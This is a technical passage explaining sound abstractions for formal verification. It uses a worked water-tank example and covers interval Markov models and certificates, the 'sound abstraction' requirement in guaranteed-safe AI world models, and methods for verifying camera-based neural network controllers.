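| Every run, always | The water always stays below 3 metres | Yes | Yes |
| Every run, eventually | The water eventually reaches 1 metre | Yes | Only if runs never stop and the abstraction matches every step |
| Some run, always | Some run stays below 2 metres forever | No | No |
| Some run, eventually | Some run reaches 2.5 metres | No | No |

The induction shows that every concrete run has a matching abstract run, so anything true of all abstract runs is also true of all concrete ones. It doesn't show that every abstract run has a matching concrete run. A counterexample is an abstract run that reaches a bad state, and it may have no concrete match, so the failure in the three-cell model is not evidence of danger in the tank.

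Some safety requirements combine the two kinds. One formula on the slides requires that, whatever has happened so far, some continuation leads to a reset state. An engineer might want this of any machine that people must be able to stop. An over-approximation could satisfy the formula only because of a transition that the real machine lacks. The proof would then hold for the model, but the real machine could reach a state from which it cannot be reset. *The Existence of Finite Abstractions for Branching Time Model Checking* (2004) shows that the abstraction frameworks existing at the time could not prove every true claim of this mixed kind, or of the purely "some run" kind, and proposes a richer kind of abstract model that can.

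Freedom from deadlock, where the system never gets stuck, is a similar case. If one member of a group can move on, the whole group has a transition, which hides any member that is stuck. Clarke and colleagues therefore advise proving the stronger property that the system makes progress.

A claim that something eventually happens can be true of the larger model but false of the smaller one, or the reverse. Grumberg gives the example of a traffic light that cycles through green, yellow and red. An abstraction merges green and yellow into a single state, "go". The real light always returns to red, but the abstraction has a transition from "go" to itself, because green leads to yellow. The abstraction can therefore stay at "go" forever, so the prover cannot prove that the light ever turns red.

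The opposite error is more dangerous. Suppose the simulated light can stay green until a pedestrian presses a button, but the formal model includes only the changes of colour. The light always turns red eventually in the formal model, but it may never do so in the simulator. Leaving out the waiting steps doesn't affect a proof that red and green are never on together, because waiting leads to no new state, but it means that a proof that the light eventually turns red doesn't hold for the simulator. Cousot warns in *Abstract Interpretation in a Nutshell* that such "eventually" claims are too often true of a model and false of the system it describes. Requiring a simulation relation rules out this mistake, because the formal model has no step from green to green to match the simulator's waiting.

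The relation allows runs that end early. In the logic that Clarke and colleagues use, a run is infinite by definition. If a simulator starts in some state and crashes after ten steps, it has no infinite run from that state, so every claim about "all runs" from there is true because there are none. Before relying on a proof that something eventually happens, someone has to show that the concrete model can always take another step.

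### Models that allow too little

An under-approximation contains only behaviours of the concrete model, though usually not all of them. Any counterexample found in it also occurs in the concrete model, but a safety proof doesn't cover the behaviours it omits. Cousot describes testing this way, as examining a subset of the possible executions. Bounded model checking covers only the beginnings of executions, so it can miss later errors.

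If the simulator's pump error can be zero, the tank formula without that error is an under-approximation of the simulator, so any overflow in the formula could also occur in the simulator.

Some abstractions record both the transitions that some member of a group can make and those that every member can make. In the tank, every level in the low cell leads to the middle cell, so that transition is certain. In the middle cell, levels below 1.6 metres stay there and higher ones move up, so neither transition is certain. Grumberg describes model checking on such models, with three possible answers (true, false and unknown). Checking whether the tank is safe from overflow gives unknown, which is more accurate than reporting a counterexample. However, standard model checkers don't work on these models, so people have to write special ones.

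Many simplified models are neither over- nor under-approximations. One natural simplification of the tank lets the midpoint of each cell stand for the whole cell. The low cell's midpoint, 0.5, leads to 1.45, which is in the middle cell. The middle cell's midpoint, 1.5, leads to 1.95, so the water stays in the middle cell forever. In this model the level provably never reaches 2 metres, but the real tank passes 2 metres by the third step. If the rim were at that height, the real tank would overflow even though the proof about the model was valid.

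The midpoint model lacks the transition from middle to high, and it contains an endless stay in the middle cell that no real run matches. A property proved for it may therefore fail in the larger model, and a counterexample found in it may not match any real run. Models that use average values or typical behaviour can have the same fault, and the prover's output will not reveal it.

### "Sound abstraction" in guaranteed-safe AI

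In a footnote, Dalrymple and colleagues define the "sound abstraction" that they require of level 4 world models. The concrete model has a set of states *X* and a rule *f* that gives, for each state, a probability distribution over the next state. The abstraction has a set of states *A* and a similar rule *g*. A relation *a* assigns to each concrete state a set of abstract ones. The abstraction is sound if

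f ∘ a ⪯ a ∘ g.

The parts of these expressions fit together only from left to right, although mathematicians usually read such expressions from right to left. On the left side, the concrete model takes a step and *a* then gives the abstract states for the result. On the right side, *a* gives the abstract states first and the abstraction then takes the step. If we ignore the probabilities, ⪯ can be read as "is contained in". For example, the tank goes from 1.2 metres to 1.8, which is in the middle cell. The abstraction, starting from the middle cell, can go to the middle or the high cell. These include the middle cell, as the definition requires.

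If every concrete state belongs to exactly one group, this is the same condition on transitions as in existential abstraction. If groups overlap, it differs from the simulation relation defined above, because for each concrete step *s* → *t*, every partner of *t* must have a transition from some partner of *s*. The footnote gives "reverse simulation" as another name for the concept, which fits the safety argument, since that starts from a partner of the last state of a bad run and works back to the start.

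That argument requires three conditions beyond the formula. Every concrete state must have at least one partner. Otherwise, a relation that assigns no abstract states to anything would satisfy the formula, since the empty set is contained in every set. All partners of a starting state must be starting states, and all partners of a bad state must be bad. These conditions are easy to add, but a certificate that covered only the formula would not establish safety.

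Probabilities raise a further difficulty because the footnote's *g* assigns a single distribution to each abstract state. In the tank's middle cell, a level of 1.2 metres is certain to stay in the cell and a level of 1.7 is certain to leave it. No single distribution describes both, and a fifty-fifty chance would be wrong for every level in the cell. The paper's formal definition of a world model instead allows a set of distributions, which could include both certainties. The footnote does not define ⪯ for distributions, so it is unclear how to compare the two sides when chance is involved.

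The way safety proofs carry over explains why the framework advises over-approximating "if feasible". Extra behaviours in the model lead at worst to a false alarm, but a missing one can lead to a proof that an unsafe system is safe. The words "if feasible" matter because a model in which anything can happen next, though a sound abstraction of every system, is useless for proving any of them safe. A model of human behaviour could easily come close to this if its designers include everything a person might conceivably do.

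The loss of accuracy that Dalrymple and colleagues associate with more abstract states endangers a proof if it makes the model's predictions false, but not if it only makes them imprecise. From the middle cell, the three-cell model predicts that the water will be in the middle or the high cell, which is imprecise but always true. The midpoint model predicts only the middle cell, which is sometimes false. Dalrymple and colleagues explicitly allow a world model's predictions to be imprecise.

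The three-cell model's vagueness can even be an advantage. If the pump is off by up to 20 centimetres at each step, the tank still moves between cells only in ways the model allows. The proof that the water stays below 3 metres therefore still holds, even though the exact formula now gives the wrong level at almost every step.

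## Turning continuous and random dynamics into finite models

A short calculation by hand was enough for the tank's three cells. For systems with several variables, tools build the cells and transitions by a fixed procedure. The abstraction is sound as long as the tools include every transition between cells that the continuous system can make.

### Building a grid

The tool divides the states of interest into boxes and treats everything outside them as extra cells. For each box and each command the controller can send, it computes a set containing every state the system can reach in one step. It then adds a transition to every cell the set touches. The set may be larger than necessary, but it must not omit a reachable state.

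Interval arithmetic computes such a set by replacing each number in the formula with a range. For the tank's middle cell, halving the range from 1 to 2 gives 0.5 to 1, and adding 1.2 gives 1.7 to 2.2 metres. This result is exact because the level occurs only once in the formula. The formula x − 0.5x + 1.2 describes the same tank, but interval arithmetic treats its two *x*'s as independent, so for the low cell it gives 0.7 to 2.2 metres instead of 1.2 to 1.7. This adds transitions to the low and high cells.

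Another method follows only the centre of a cell and limits how far the other states can drift from it. A Lipschitz constant *L* is a number such that two states at a distance *r* are at most *L·r* apart after one step. The tank's constant is 0.5, since halving the level also halves any difference in level. If *f*(*c*) is the next level after *c*, a cell with centre *c* and half-width *r* leads only to levels between

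f(c) − L·r and f(c) + L·r.

The centre of the middle cell, 1.5, maps to 1.95, and the cell's half-width shrinks from 0.5 to 0.25, so the result is again 1.7 to 2.2. If the pump can be off by up to *d* metres, the range grows by *d* at each end. The midpoint model in the previous section calculated *f*(*c*) correctly but was unsound because it left out *L·r*.

Reissig, Weber and Rungger (2015), in *Feedback Refinement Relations for the Synthesis of Symbolic Controllers*, replace the single constant with a bound that can differ between variables and commands. In one example, a vehicle must patrol forever between two areas of a maze without touching the obstacles. The grid has 91,035 boxes, each 0.2 units wide in both directions and covering about 10 degrees of heading, and the controller can choose among 49 combinations of speed and steering angle. In one step at the fastest command, uncertainty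 about the heading widens the half-width in position from 0.1 to about 0.13 units, while at a standstill the half-width stays at 0.1.

The tool built the abstraction, which has 37,266,181 transitions, and found a controller in under three seconds. Using the worst case for every command instead raised the number of transitions by only 16 per cent, but no controller could complete the patrol in the resulting abstraction.

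This model also makes time discrete, recording the vehicle's state every 0.3 time units. The vehicle can travel about one and a half boxes in that time. The guarantee applies only at the recorded moments, so the vehicle might clip the corner of an obstacle between them. Engineers can rule this out by strengthening the specification, for example by making the obstacles larger in the model than they are in reality.

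### How errors grow and what precision costs

The Lipschitz constant also determines how much of an old error remains when a new one occurs. If each step adds an error of at most *d* and multiplies earlier errors by at most *L*, the total after *n* steps is at most

d(1 + L + L² + … + Lⁿ⁻¹).

For the tank this sum is always less than 2*d*. The original proof left 10 centimetres below the rim, so the tank is safe if the pump is never off by more than 5 centimetres in any step. With *L* = 1 the errors add up without being magnified. With *L* = 1.1, an error of one millimetre at each step can grow to about 1.16 metres after fifty steps. Finding a valid *d* for an existing simulator is a separate problem.

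A grid adds its own error because the tool replaces each set with all the cells it touches. With cells of width *w*, this raises the upper end of the set by less than *w* at each step, and by less than 2*w* in total for the tank. Cells of 5 centimetres are therefore certain to be fine enough to prove that the tank never overflows at 2.5 metres. Wider cells may also be enough if their edges fall in the right places.

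Covering the tank up to the rim takes 50 such cells. With 50 cells per variable, two tanks need 2,500, and a system with twelve variables needs about 2 × 10²⁰. For a second example, an aircraft landing, Reissig and colleagues divided each of three variables into 210 parts, which gave 9,261,000 cells, and the tool took 674 seconds to compute the transitions. At the same resolution, the twelve-variable quadrotor from the competition for neural controllers would need about 7 × 10²⁷ cells. Halving the width of the cells in every dimension would multiply that number by 4,096.

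The tool can gain some precision without adding more boxes by temporarily splitting a box, calculating where each part leads and combining the results. This removes some unnecessary transitions, but it does not solve the problem of dimension. It takes more time but hardly more memory.

### The rounded tank

Rounding to the nearest value on a grid is unsound, although it looks similar to this procedure. Suppose the pump always delivers 0.1 metres too much, so the next level is 0.5x + 1.3, and a modeller rounds each result to the nearest metre.

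| Step | True level (m) | Rounded model (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.3 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.95 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.275 | 2 |
| 4 | 2.4375 | 2 |
| 5 | 2.51875 | 2 |

The rounded model stays at 2 metres because each step raises the level to 2.3, which is then rounded back to 2. A prover could correctly prove that this model never goes above 2 metres, and any number of test runs of the same model would give the same result, even though the real tank overflows at the fifth step.

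In a sound grid with the same resolution, the value 2 would stand for all levels from 1.5 up to 2.5 metres. These lead to levels from 2.05 up to 2.55, so the abstraction has a transition to overflow and the proof fails, as it should.

Abate describes another remedy, which is to keep the approximate model, calculate how far it can differ from the original and tighten the requirement by that amount. Rounding to whole metres introduces an error of at most 0.5 metres at each step and at most 1 metre in total. To show that the true level stays below 2.5 metres, a prover would have to show that the rounded level stays below 1.5 metres, but the rounded level reaches 2 metres, so this proof fails too.

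### Controllers designed on the grid

A tool can search the abstraction for commands that keep the system safe, as in the maze, instead of checking a finished controller. This requires more than the ordinary simulation relation, because the controller's choices must also work in the original system.

A common extension, the alternating simulation relation, requires a matching concrete command for every abstract one, but the match may depend on the exact concrete state. Reissig and colleagues give an example in which two states share a cell and each needs a different command to leave it. In either state, the other command leaves the system where it is. In the abstraction, a single command always leads out of the cell. A real controller that receives only the current cell cannot determine which command to send, so the system may stay there forever. The finished controller may also have to contain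 the entire abstraction, with millions of states and perhaps billions of transitions.

Their feedback refinement relation avoids both problems. Whenever the concrete state *s* has the abstract partner *a*, two conditions must hold:

1. Every command available in *a* is also available in *s*.
2. If such a command can take the concrete system from *s* to *t*, the same command can take the abstraction from *a* to every partner of *t*.

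The ordinary simulation relation requires a transition to only one partner of *t*. Requiring a transition to every partner matters when cells overlap or sensors are imprecise. If a level of 1.99 metres might register as either the middle or the high cell, the controller has to handle both.

If these conditions hold and the controller satisfies the translated specification in the abstraction, it also satisfies the original specification in the concrete system. There it needs only a quantizer, a component that reports the current cell. Reissig and colleagues also prove a converse, that any pairing of states that guarantees this for every possible controller must be a feedback refinement relation. The grid procedure described above produces such a relation automatically.

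In the landing example, the team also allowed for imprecise instruments by enlarging each box by the largest measurement error. Adding that error to the model's transitions instead can fail. The paper gives a small counterexample in which the resulting controller is correct in the altered model but never reaches its goal in the real loop. This happens because the altered model applies the error to the state itself and assumes the controller receives the resulting state exactly, whereas a real measurement error gives the controller an incorrect reading of the state.

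### Probability ranges

So far, the pump error could be anything within its limits. Engineers often also know how likely different errors are. Suppose the rim is at 3 metres and the pump normally adds 1.2 metres, but at each step it has a 10 per cent chance of surging and adding 1.7 metres instead. The abstraction now needs probabilities, and a single probability for each move between cells is not enough, because two levels in the same cell can have different chances of moving to the next cell.

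An interval Markov decision process has finitely many states and actions, and for every state, action and next state it gives a range from the lowest to the highest transition probability. At each step the controller chooses the action, and an imagined adversary chooses any probabilities that lie within the ranges and add up to 1. The tank has only one action, so it is an interval Markov chain in the terminology of *Formal Abstraction of General Stochastic Systems via Noise Partitioning* (2023). The abstraction is sound only if each range contains the true probability for every state in the cell, as *Robustly Complete Finite-State Abstractions for Verification of Stochastic Systems* (2022) requires.

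Gracia and Lahijanian (2025), in *Beyond Interval MDPs*, set the lower end of each probability range to the total probability of the random outcomes that take the whole current cell into the target cell. The upper end is the total probability of the outcomes that take any part of it there. From the high cell, a normal step leads to levels between 2.2 and 2.7 metres and a surge to levels between 2.7 and 3.2. Only a surge can cause an overflow, and it does not always do so, so the range for overflow is 0 to 10 per cent.

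| From | To middle | To high | To overflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90–100% | 0–10% | 0 |
| Middle | 0–90% | 10–100% | 0 |
| High | 0 | 90–100% | 0–10% |

To find the highest possible chance of an overflow within three steps, the tool works backwards. From the high cell, the chance is at most 10 per cent within one step, and at most 10 + 0.9 × 10 = 19 per cent within two. From the middle cell, the tank cannot overflow in one step. Within two steps the chance is at most 10 per cent, because the adversary can move the tank to the high cell with certainty. From the low cell, the adversary does best to move to the middle cell with probability 0.9 and to the high cell with probability 0.1. The chance of overflow within three steps is therefore at most

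0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 19% = 10.9%.

The true chance is much smaller, because a tank that starts below 1 metre can overflow within three steps only if all three are surges, which has a probability of 0.1 per cent. The bound is correct but more than a hundred times too high, mainly because the abstraction allows a tank that has just risen to 1.2 metres to move to the high cell in one normal step.

These calculations are efficient once the finite model exists. *Scalable control synthesis for stochastic systems via structural IMDP abstractions* (2024) notes that algorithms find the bounds and the best strategy in time polynomial in the size of the finite model, although that size is still subject to state explosion.

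### A dispute about coarse-graining

Dalrymple discusses this approach with a critic in the comments on the online essay *A list of core AI safety problems*. The essay concedes that nobody will know enough about the world to prove that an unfortunate coincidence couldn't cause a catastrophe, so it proposes guaranteed bounds on the probability of catastrophe instead.

The critic doubts that this is feasible even in principle, because the world model would have too many states and actions. The critic sees two ways to stay within a computing budget. The tool can examine as many combinations of state and action as the budget allows and miss the rest, or it can merge states and "accept a dependence on the quality of your coarse-graining".

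Dalrymple agrees that merging states is essential, expects machine learning to do most of it, and accepts that tighter bounds take more computing time. But he maintains that a finite calculation can produce a sound bound for a model with uncountably many states, citing interval Markov decision processes as an example. The bound might be too loose to justify using a proposed policy, in which case the policy would not be released. He contrasts this outcome with "foom", slang for an AI system's runaway growth in capability.

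Both claims can be tested on the tank with surges. The table gives the bound on overflow within three steps for grids of different sizes. The last column uses a refinement by Gracia and Lahijanian, explained below.

| Cells below the rim | Bound with a range for each cell | Bound with probabilities for sets of cells |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10.9% | 10.9% |
| 6 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 12 | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| 96 | 0.3% | 0.1% |

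Every figure in the table is a valid upper limit on the true risk of 0.1 per cent, and each came from a finite calculation, even though the tank has infinitely many possible levels. Dalrymple is therefore right about soundness. But if a regulator permitted a risk of at most 0.5 per cent, the tank would be five times safer than required, yet the limits from the three smaller grids would be too high for approval. Only the 96-cell grid gives a low enough limit. The critic is therefore right that the verdict depends on the quality of the coarse-graining, although with a sound method, poor coarse-graining can only lead to wrongly rejecting a safe tank.

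Smaller cells do not always help. With 12 cells, the bound in the middle column is slightly worse than with 6. In the 12-cell grid, a surge from a level between 2 and 2.25 metres leads to one of two cells. The probability of reaching each cell has a range of 0 to 10 per cent, so the adversary can give both 10 per cent, although the total probability of a surge is only 10 per cent. Gracia and Lahijanian describe a similar case, in which the ranges let the adversary avoid two cells although the real system reaches one or the other at least a fifth of the time.

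Their remedy assigns a fixed probability to a set of cells and lets the adversary choose only within that set. For the tank, the two cells together get a probability of 10 per cent. They prove that these bounds are never looser than those from ranges for the same division of states and noise. The calculation is also simpler. With 12 cells, the tank's bound still stays at 1 per cent, because a normal step followed by two surges can bring the water to within 2.5 centimetres of the rim, and 25-centimetre cells are too coarse to distinguish this from an overflow.

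The bound in Dalrymple's claim is sound relative to a model whose equations and probabilities someone has written down, provided the tool correctly calculates the transitions between cells. Machine learning can safely choose the cells, since a bad choice only loosens the bound. If it also supplies the transition probabilities, an error in them can make the bound false.

A finite calculation can also take far too long, and Dalrymple does not expect existing model-checking methods to scale well. He hopes that powerful AI will help search for proofs, including proofs that combine several kinds of argument instead of relying on one grid. He thinks the hard part is developing a framework for assembling world models from components.

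### Certificates instead of cells

Some proofs need no grid and instead use a certificate function, like those that Abate trains neural networks to find. A barrier function, for example, is zero or negative at every starting state and positive at every bad state, and no step can take it from zero or below to a positive value. For the original tank, with its rim at 2.5 metres and no pump error, B(x) = x − 2.4 is a barrier function. It is negative at all starting levels and at least 0.1 at all overflow levels. After one step its value is

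0.5x + 1.2 − 2.4 = 0.5(x − 2.4),

which is half the previous value and therefore has the same sign. This is the original proof about the tank, restated as a certificate.

Random systems require a statement about averages. A supermartingale is a quantity whose expected next value is never higher than its present value. If a supermartingale is never negative and is at least 1 at every bad state, the probability of ever reaching a bad state is at most its starting value. Over a limited number of steps, the quantity may rise slightly on average, as long as the total rise is added to the bound.

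For the tank with surges, the function V(x) = e^(5(x − 3)) equals 1 at the rim of 3 metres and is below 0.00005 at every starting level. Its average rises by at most 0.056 in any step, so the probability of overflow within three steps is at most about 16.8 per cent. This bound is looser than the 10.9 per cent from three cells, which fits Gracia and Lahijanian's view that such certificates are more conservative than abstractions. However, this is a single example, and a better function might give a tighter bound.

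The difficulty moves from storing cells to finding a suitable function, and failure to find one doesn't show that the system is unsafe. A certificate's guarantee, whether or not the certificate was learned, also depends on the accuracy of the model used to check it. If the pump delivers 0.1 metres more than the model predicts, the next value of *B* is 0.5B(x) + 0.1, which can be positive when B(x) is negative, so the proof no longer works.

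### Learning a smaller state space

Some systems have no available equations and too many variables for a grid. For such systems, Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2025), in *Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space*, use an encoder, a neural network that compresses each state to a few numbers. They build the grid in this smaller "latent" space, using a learned model of how the compressed state changes.

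Compression discards information, so the same latent point can have several successors. In an example from the paper, the encoder keeps only the sum z = x + y, and the next sum is 1.1x. If z = 1, the next sum could be 1.1 (when x = 1 and y = 0) or 0 (when x = 0 and y = 1). A sound model has to predict a set that includes every possible successor.

The team learns these sets by Gaussian process regression, a statistical method that predicts a function from samples and can bound its error under certain assumptions. The tool widens each predicted set by the error bound and adds transitions to every latent cell the widened set touches. It also has to translate the specification, and the latent version of an unsafe region must include every unsafe state, while the latent version of the goal must exclude every state outside the goal. To translate a region, the tool encodes many points sampled from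 it, encloses them in a convex shape and adds a margin.

Reed and colleagues tested the method on systems that have to reach a goal without leaving a permitted area or entering an unsafe one.

| System | Latent dimensions | Share of latent space proved to meet the requirement | Time to build the abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 variables | 2 | Practically all | About 8 minutes |
| 6 variables, no obstacle | 2 | All | About 30 minutes |
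| 6 variables, one obstacle | 2 | 47% | About 70 minutes |
| Robot with 26 variables | 2 | 48% | About 104 minutes |

With three variables, a grid in the original space also proved that every state reaches the goal if the tool knew the equations. When the tool learned them from data, uncertainty about slow-moving variables allowed cells to lead back to themselves, and the proof failed. With six variables, a grid in the original space took 51 minutes and proved success only for states already in the goal. The latent method is also conservative. In the six-variable system with an obstacle, about 60 per cent of the runs that started in cells marked as certain to fail avoided the obstacle and reached the goal.

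The larger systems are less complex than their dimensions suggest. The six-variable system is the three-variable one with sines and cosines added as variables. Two of the robot's 26 variables give its position in a plane, and the other 24 are distance readings that depend on that position among fixed obstacles. The learned latent space resembles a flipped map of the room. These results show that the method can discover redundancy in a state description, which is useful for robots with many sensors, but not that it could compress 26 variables that change independently. The percentages also refer to latent space, and the encoder can stretch or shrink regions, so 48 per cent of latent space need not correspond to 48 per cent of the robot's states.

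The paper gives a confidence of at least 99.99 per cent that the sampled points did not lead to a wrong translation of the permitted area, the goal or the unsafe regions in its abstractions. This figure does not include the risk that the error in the learned dynamics exceeds the error bound.

That bound holds only if the dynamics are smooth enough for the chosen regression method and someone knows a limit on how quickly they can vary. Without such a limit, an unknown function could take any value between two samples. The bound also assumes enough noise-free data to train an accurate model. The smoothness assumption is especially hard to justify for the robot, because its distance readings jump when an obstacle's edge comes into view. Reed and colleagues acknowledge that the regression method cannot strictly represent these jumps, but they argue that a continuous set of predictions can enclose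 them with some loss of precision. If the smoothness assumptions fail, the proof can fail too, and the 99.99 per cent does not account for that possibility.

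## Cameras, contact forces and neural networks

An aircraft that steers itself along a runway by camera has few state variables. Given the steering angle, two short equations describe how its distance from the centre line and its heading change. But a neural network computes the steering angle from a camera image, and nobody has a compact equation for that image. The image depends on paint, weather and skid marks, and a simulator uses a renderer to produce it.

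A prover can work without camera images if it is given the steering commands that can follow from each state. A replacement for the camera therefore keeps all of the simulator's behaviours if, at every state, it allows every command that the simulator's images could cause, even if its own images look wrong.

### A small network in place of the camera

In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021), Katz, Corso and colleagues replaced the camera of a taxiing Cessna with a trained network. They took 10,000 images from a flight simulator, recorded the aircraft's position and heading for each, and reduced the images to the 8 by 16 grey pixels that the controller accepts. They used this data to train a generative adversarial network, in which one network generates images and a second learns to distinguish them from real ones. The generator takes the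 aircraft's position and heading, plus two random numbers, called latent variables, that account for differences between images from the same state, such as whether a dash of the centre line is in view.

The generator's output has the same format as the controller's input, so the team could join the two into a single network with four inputs instead of 128. They divided the positions and headings into 16,384 cells and used a verification tool to bound the steering angle in each cell over all latent values. Using a grid abstraction like those in the previous section, they then proved that an aircraft starting anywhere on the runway with a small heading error stays on the runway. The aircraft gets close to the centre line within 16 seconds if its initial heading is within 10 degrees of straight.

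The proof covers the images the generator can produce, and the team had to restrict these. The tool could not handle their first generator, so they trained a simpler network to imitate it. They also noticed faulty images near the ends of the latent range, so they cut the range from ±1 to ±0.8. Each latent variable has a uniform distribution, so the proof covers only 64 per cent of the latent inputs sampled in training. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) lists the reduction of the images from 200 by 360 colour pixels as a further simplification.

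Katz and colleagues checked how well the generator reproduces the simulator's output by calculating the distance from each training image to the nearest image the generator can make. Exact matches are unlikely, and in the worst case the line at the runway's edge had a slightly different angle. A small difference in pixels can greatly change the network's steering command, so the method doesn't establish that the model allows every command the simulator could cause. The training images also came from a single 200-metre stretch of one runway.

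Later papers disagree about the latent variables. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) removes them, so that each state has exactly one image, and treats the variation they introduce as spurious. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, object that variation in the environment is what makes the problem hard. Their objection holds for a proof about a simulator whenever the simulator can produce different images at the same state. A model with one image per state then has the same fault as the tank's midpoint model, because it allows only one command where the simulator allows several.

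Akinwande and colleagues instead give each latent variable a physical meaning, such as the lighting, and a range. During training the lighting stays the same throughout a run, but in the verified model it can change at every step, which adds behaviours without removing any. Their network reproduces unseen simulator images more faithfully than earlier generators with up to 130 times as many parameters.

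The researchers tested their verification procedure on a car that brakes for an obstacle. The procedure settles a cell of the state space by either proving it safe or finding a failing run from it. With an existing generator of grey images, it settled the whole state space, whereas the best earlier tool had left 38 per cent unsettled. With colour images and the researchers' own network, it settled more than 80 per cent. The share proved safe may be smaller than these figures. The results apply only to images produced by the networks, and nobody has proved that these cover the images the simulator produces.

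### A table of measured errors

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, removed images from the model altogether. They studied TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network that estimates an aircraft's position and heading from a picture. They ran it on 11,108 images with known answers and counted its mistakes. For the heading, which they divided into three classes, the counts were:

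| True class | Estimated as 0 | Estimated as 1 | Estimated as 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 |
| 1 | 91 | 2,010 | 0 |
| 2 | 744 | 211 | 1,017 |

Dividing each count by its row total gives a probability. An aircraft in class 2, for example, appears to be in class 0 with probability 744/1,972, or 37.7 per cent. A probabilistic model checker combines these probabilities with simple models of the aircraft and its controller to calculate the probability that the aircraft ever leaves the taxiway or turns too far. The size of the table depends only on the number of classes, so the network can be any size.

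The calculation assumes that the images are representative, that their distribution never changes, and that the error at each step is independent of earlier ones. In class 2, three consecutive readings of class 0 therefore have a probability of 0.377³, or 5.4 per cent. But if a low sun that stays in view causes the errors, the second and third may be almost certain once the first has occurred, and the probability could be close to 37.7 per cent.

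The model also treats mistaking class 1 for class 2 as impossible, because the table shows no such error in 2,101 images. However, an error rate of up to 0.14 per cent is still compatible with those data at 95 per cent confidence. Păsăreanu and colleagues also calculated confidence intervals for the final result. These intervals allow for the limited number of images but not for errors that persist from one image to the next. An interval Markov decision process could allow for differences between states within a class.

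*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) builds its model of perception from complete runs, computes a worst-case probability, and separately checks whether the guarantee holds where the system is deployed.

### Contracts on perception error

A perception contract replaces probabilities with limits. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) defines it as a map *M* from each true state *x* to a set *M*(*x*) of possible readings. The contract must meet two conditions, which together guarantee that the actual system is safe. The actual reading must always lie in *M*(*x*) in every state and environment the claim covers, and the system must meet its safety requirement whichever readings from *M*(*x*) the controller receives. Larger sets make the first condition easier to meet and the second harder.

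The definition looks circular because the contract must hold at every state the system can reach, and finding those states requires the contract. The paper's solution is to start with a very crude over-approximation of the reachable states. A contract that holds at every state in this larger set can still be strong enough to prove a much tighter requirement.

If someone proves the first condition, the model keeps all of the simulator's behaviours, but in practice the evidence for the condition is often a sample. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) reports that researchers have built contracts from data for lane keeping and automated landing, and that they can use such contracts to prove rigorously that a car stays in its lane. One premise of such a proof still rests on data.

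*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) attaches a probability to this premise. It divides the state space into regions and records each run's largest perception error in each region. For each region, a statistical method called conformal prediction then selects one of these maxima as the bound. With 99 runs and an allowed failure rate of 5 per cent, it selects the 95th smallest. A new run from the same distribution then has at most a 5 per cent chance of exceeding the bound. This holds even if errors persist from one image to the next, as they can in the taxiing example, because each run contributes only its largest error.

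Failure rates can add up across regions, so keeping the total to 5 per cent over ten regions requires a rate of 0.5 per cent in each, which takes at least 199 runs through each region. The runs must also come from the controller under study, since a different controller would visit different states.

*Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (Sun, Yang and Mitra, 2023) inverts the map from true values to readings. Its contract takes a reading and returns a set that contains the true value with high probability. A quadcopter whose controller used this set landed safely on its pad, while one without it did not.

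Other work aims to prove the error bound. *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (2026) uses the geometry of the camera, and *Perception with Guarantees* (2026) uses reachability analysis. Such a proof needs a description of every image the camera could produce.

### Bounds on every image

Abstract rendering computes such a description from the renderer itself. *Abstract Rendering* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) applies it to scenes made of Gaussian splats, which are blurred, coloured, partly transparent blobs in three-dimensional space. The renderer projects each blob onto the image and blends the colours, with nearer blobs partly hiding those behind them. The paper's tool, AbstractSplat, takes a range of camera positions and angles instead of a single view, and carries upper and lower bounds through each operation to get a range of colours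 for every pixel.

Two operations required new methods. Bounding the inverse of a matrix directly gives very loose results, so the tool approximates the inverse with a series of additions and multiplications and bounds the remainder. Sorting the blobs by distance is a worse problem because a small camera movement can change the order. If the tool bounds each place in the order separately, it may count the same blob more than once. The tool instead compares each pair of blobs, which gives the same image as sorting for a fixed camera. In an example with three blobs, this lowered the upper bound for one pixel's red value from 0.653 to 0.575, while the highest value found by sampling was 0.574.

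Li and colleagues prove that the computed ranges contain every image the splat renderer can produce from the permitted positions. The proof doesn't cover rounding. The table shows the average width of the ranges. A width of 0 means that a pixel's colour is known exactly, and 1.73 means that it could be anything from black to white.

| Scene | Camera movement, in the scene's units | Time | Average width, computed | Average width, sampled |
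|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airport | Position ±0.5 | 20 min | 0.64 | 0.07 |
| Airport | One angle ±0.001 | 20 min | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| Toy bulldozer | Position ±0.1, in 20 parts | 45 min | 0.85 | 0.31 |
| Pine trees | Sideways ±10, in 200 parts | 82 min | 0.41 | 0.18 |

The true width lies between the last two columns, because samples can miss the extremes. The airport scene has 878,217 blobs, and its images are 160 by 160 pixels. At 20 minutes per cell, covering the 16,384 cells of the taxiing problem would take about 227 days on one machine.

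In a second paper with the main title *Abstract Rendering*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2025) extend the method to neural radiance fields, which store a scene in a neural network, and to splat scenes with up to a million blobs. They report that their ranges exceed sampled ranges by up to 3 per cent, far less than in the table, though the two papers may measure this differently. They also pass the ranges to networks that classify images, detect objects or estimate positions. In one example, they certify the viewing angles from which a network recognises an aeroplane. In their slides, Ji and colleagues describe this as an open-loop pipeline, meaning the network's output does not move the camera. To prove that an aircraft stays on the runway, someone would have to turn the certified position errors into a perception contract and add the aircraft's motion.

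Verification is simpler for flat scenes, because exact formulas describe how a flat surface's image changes when the camera moves or turns in any direction. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) uses these formulas and reports run times up to 89 per cent shorter and bounds 7 per cent tighter. The formulas suit a runway, which is nearly flat, but not a vehicle parked on it.

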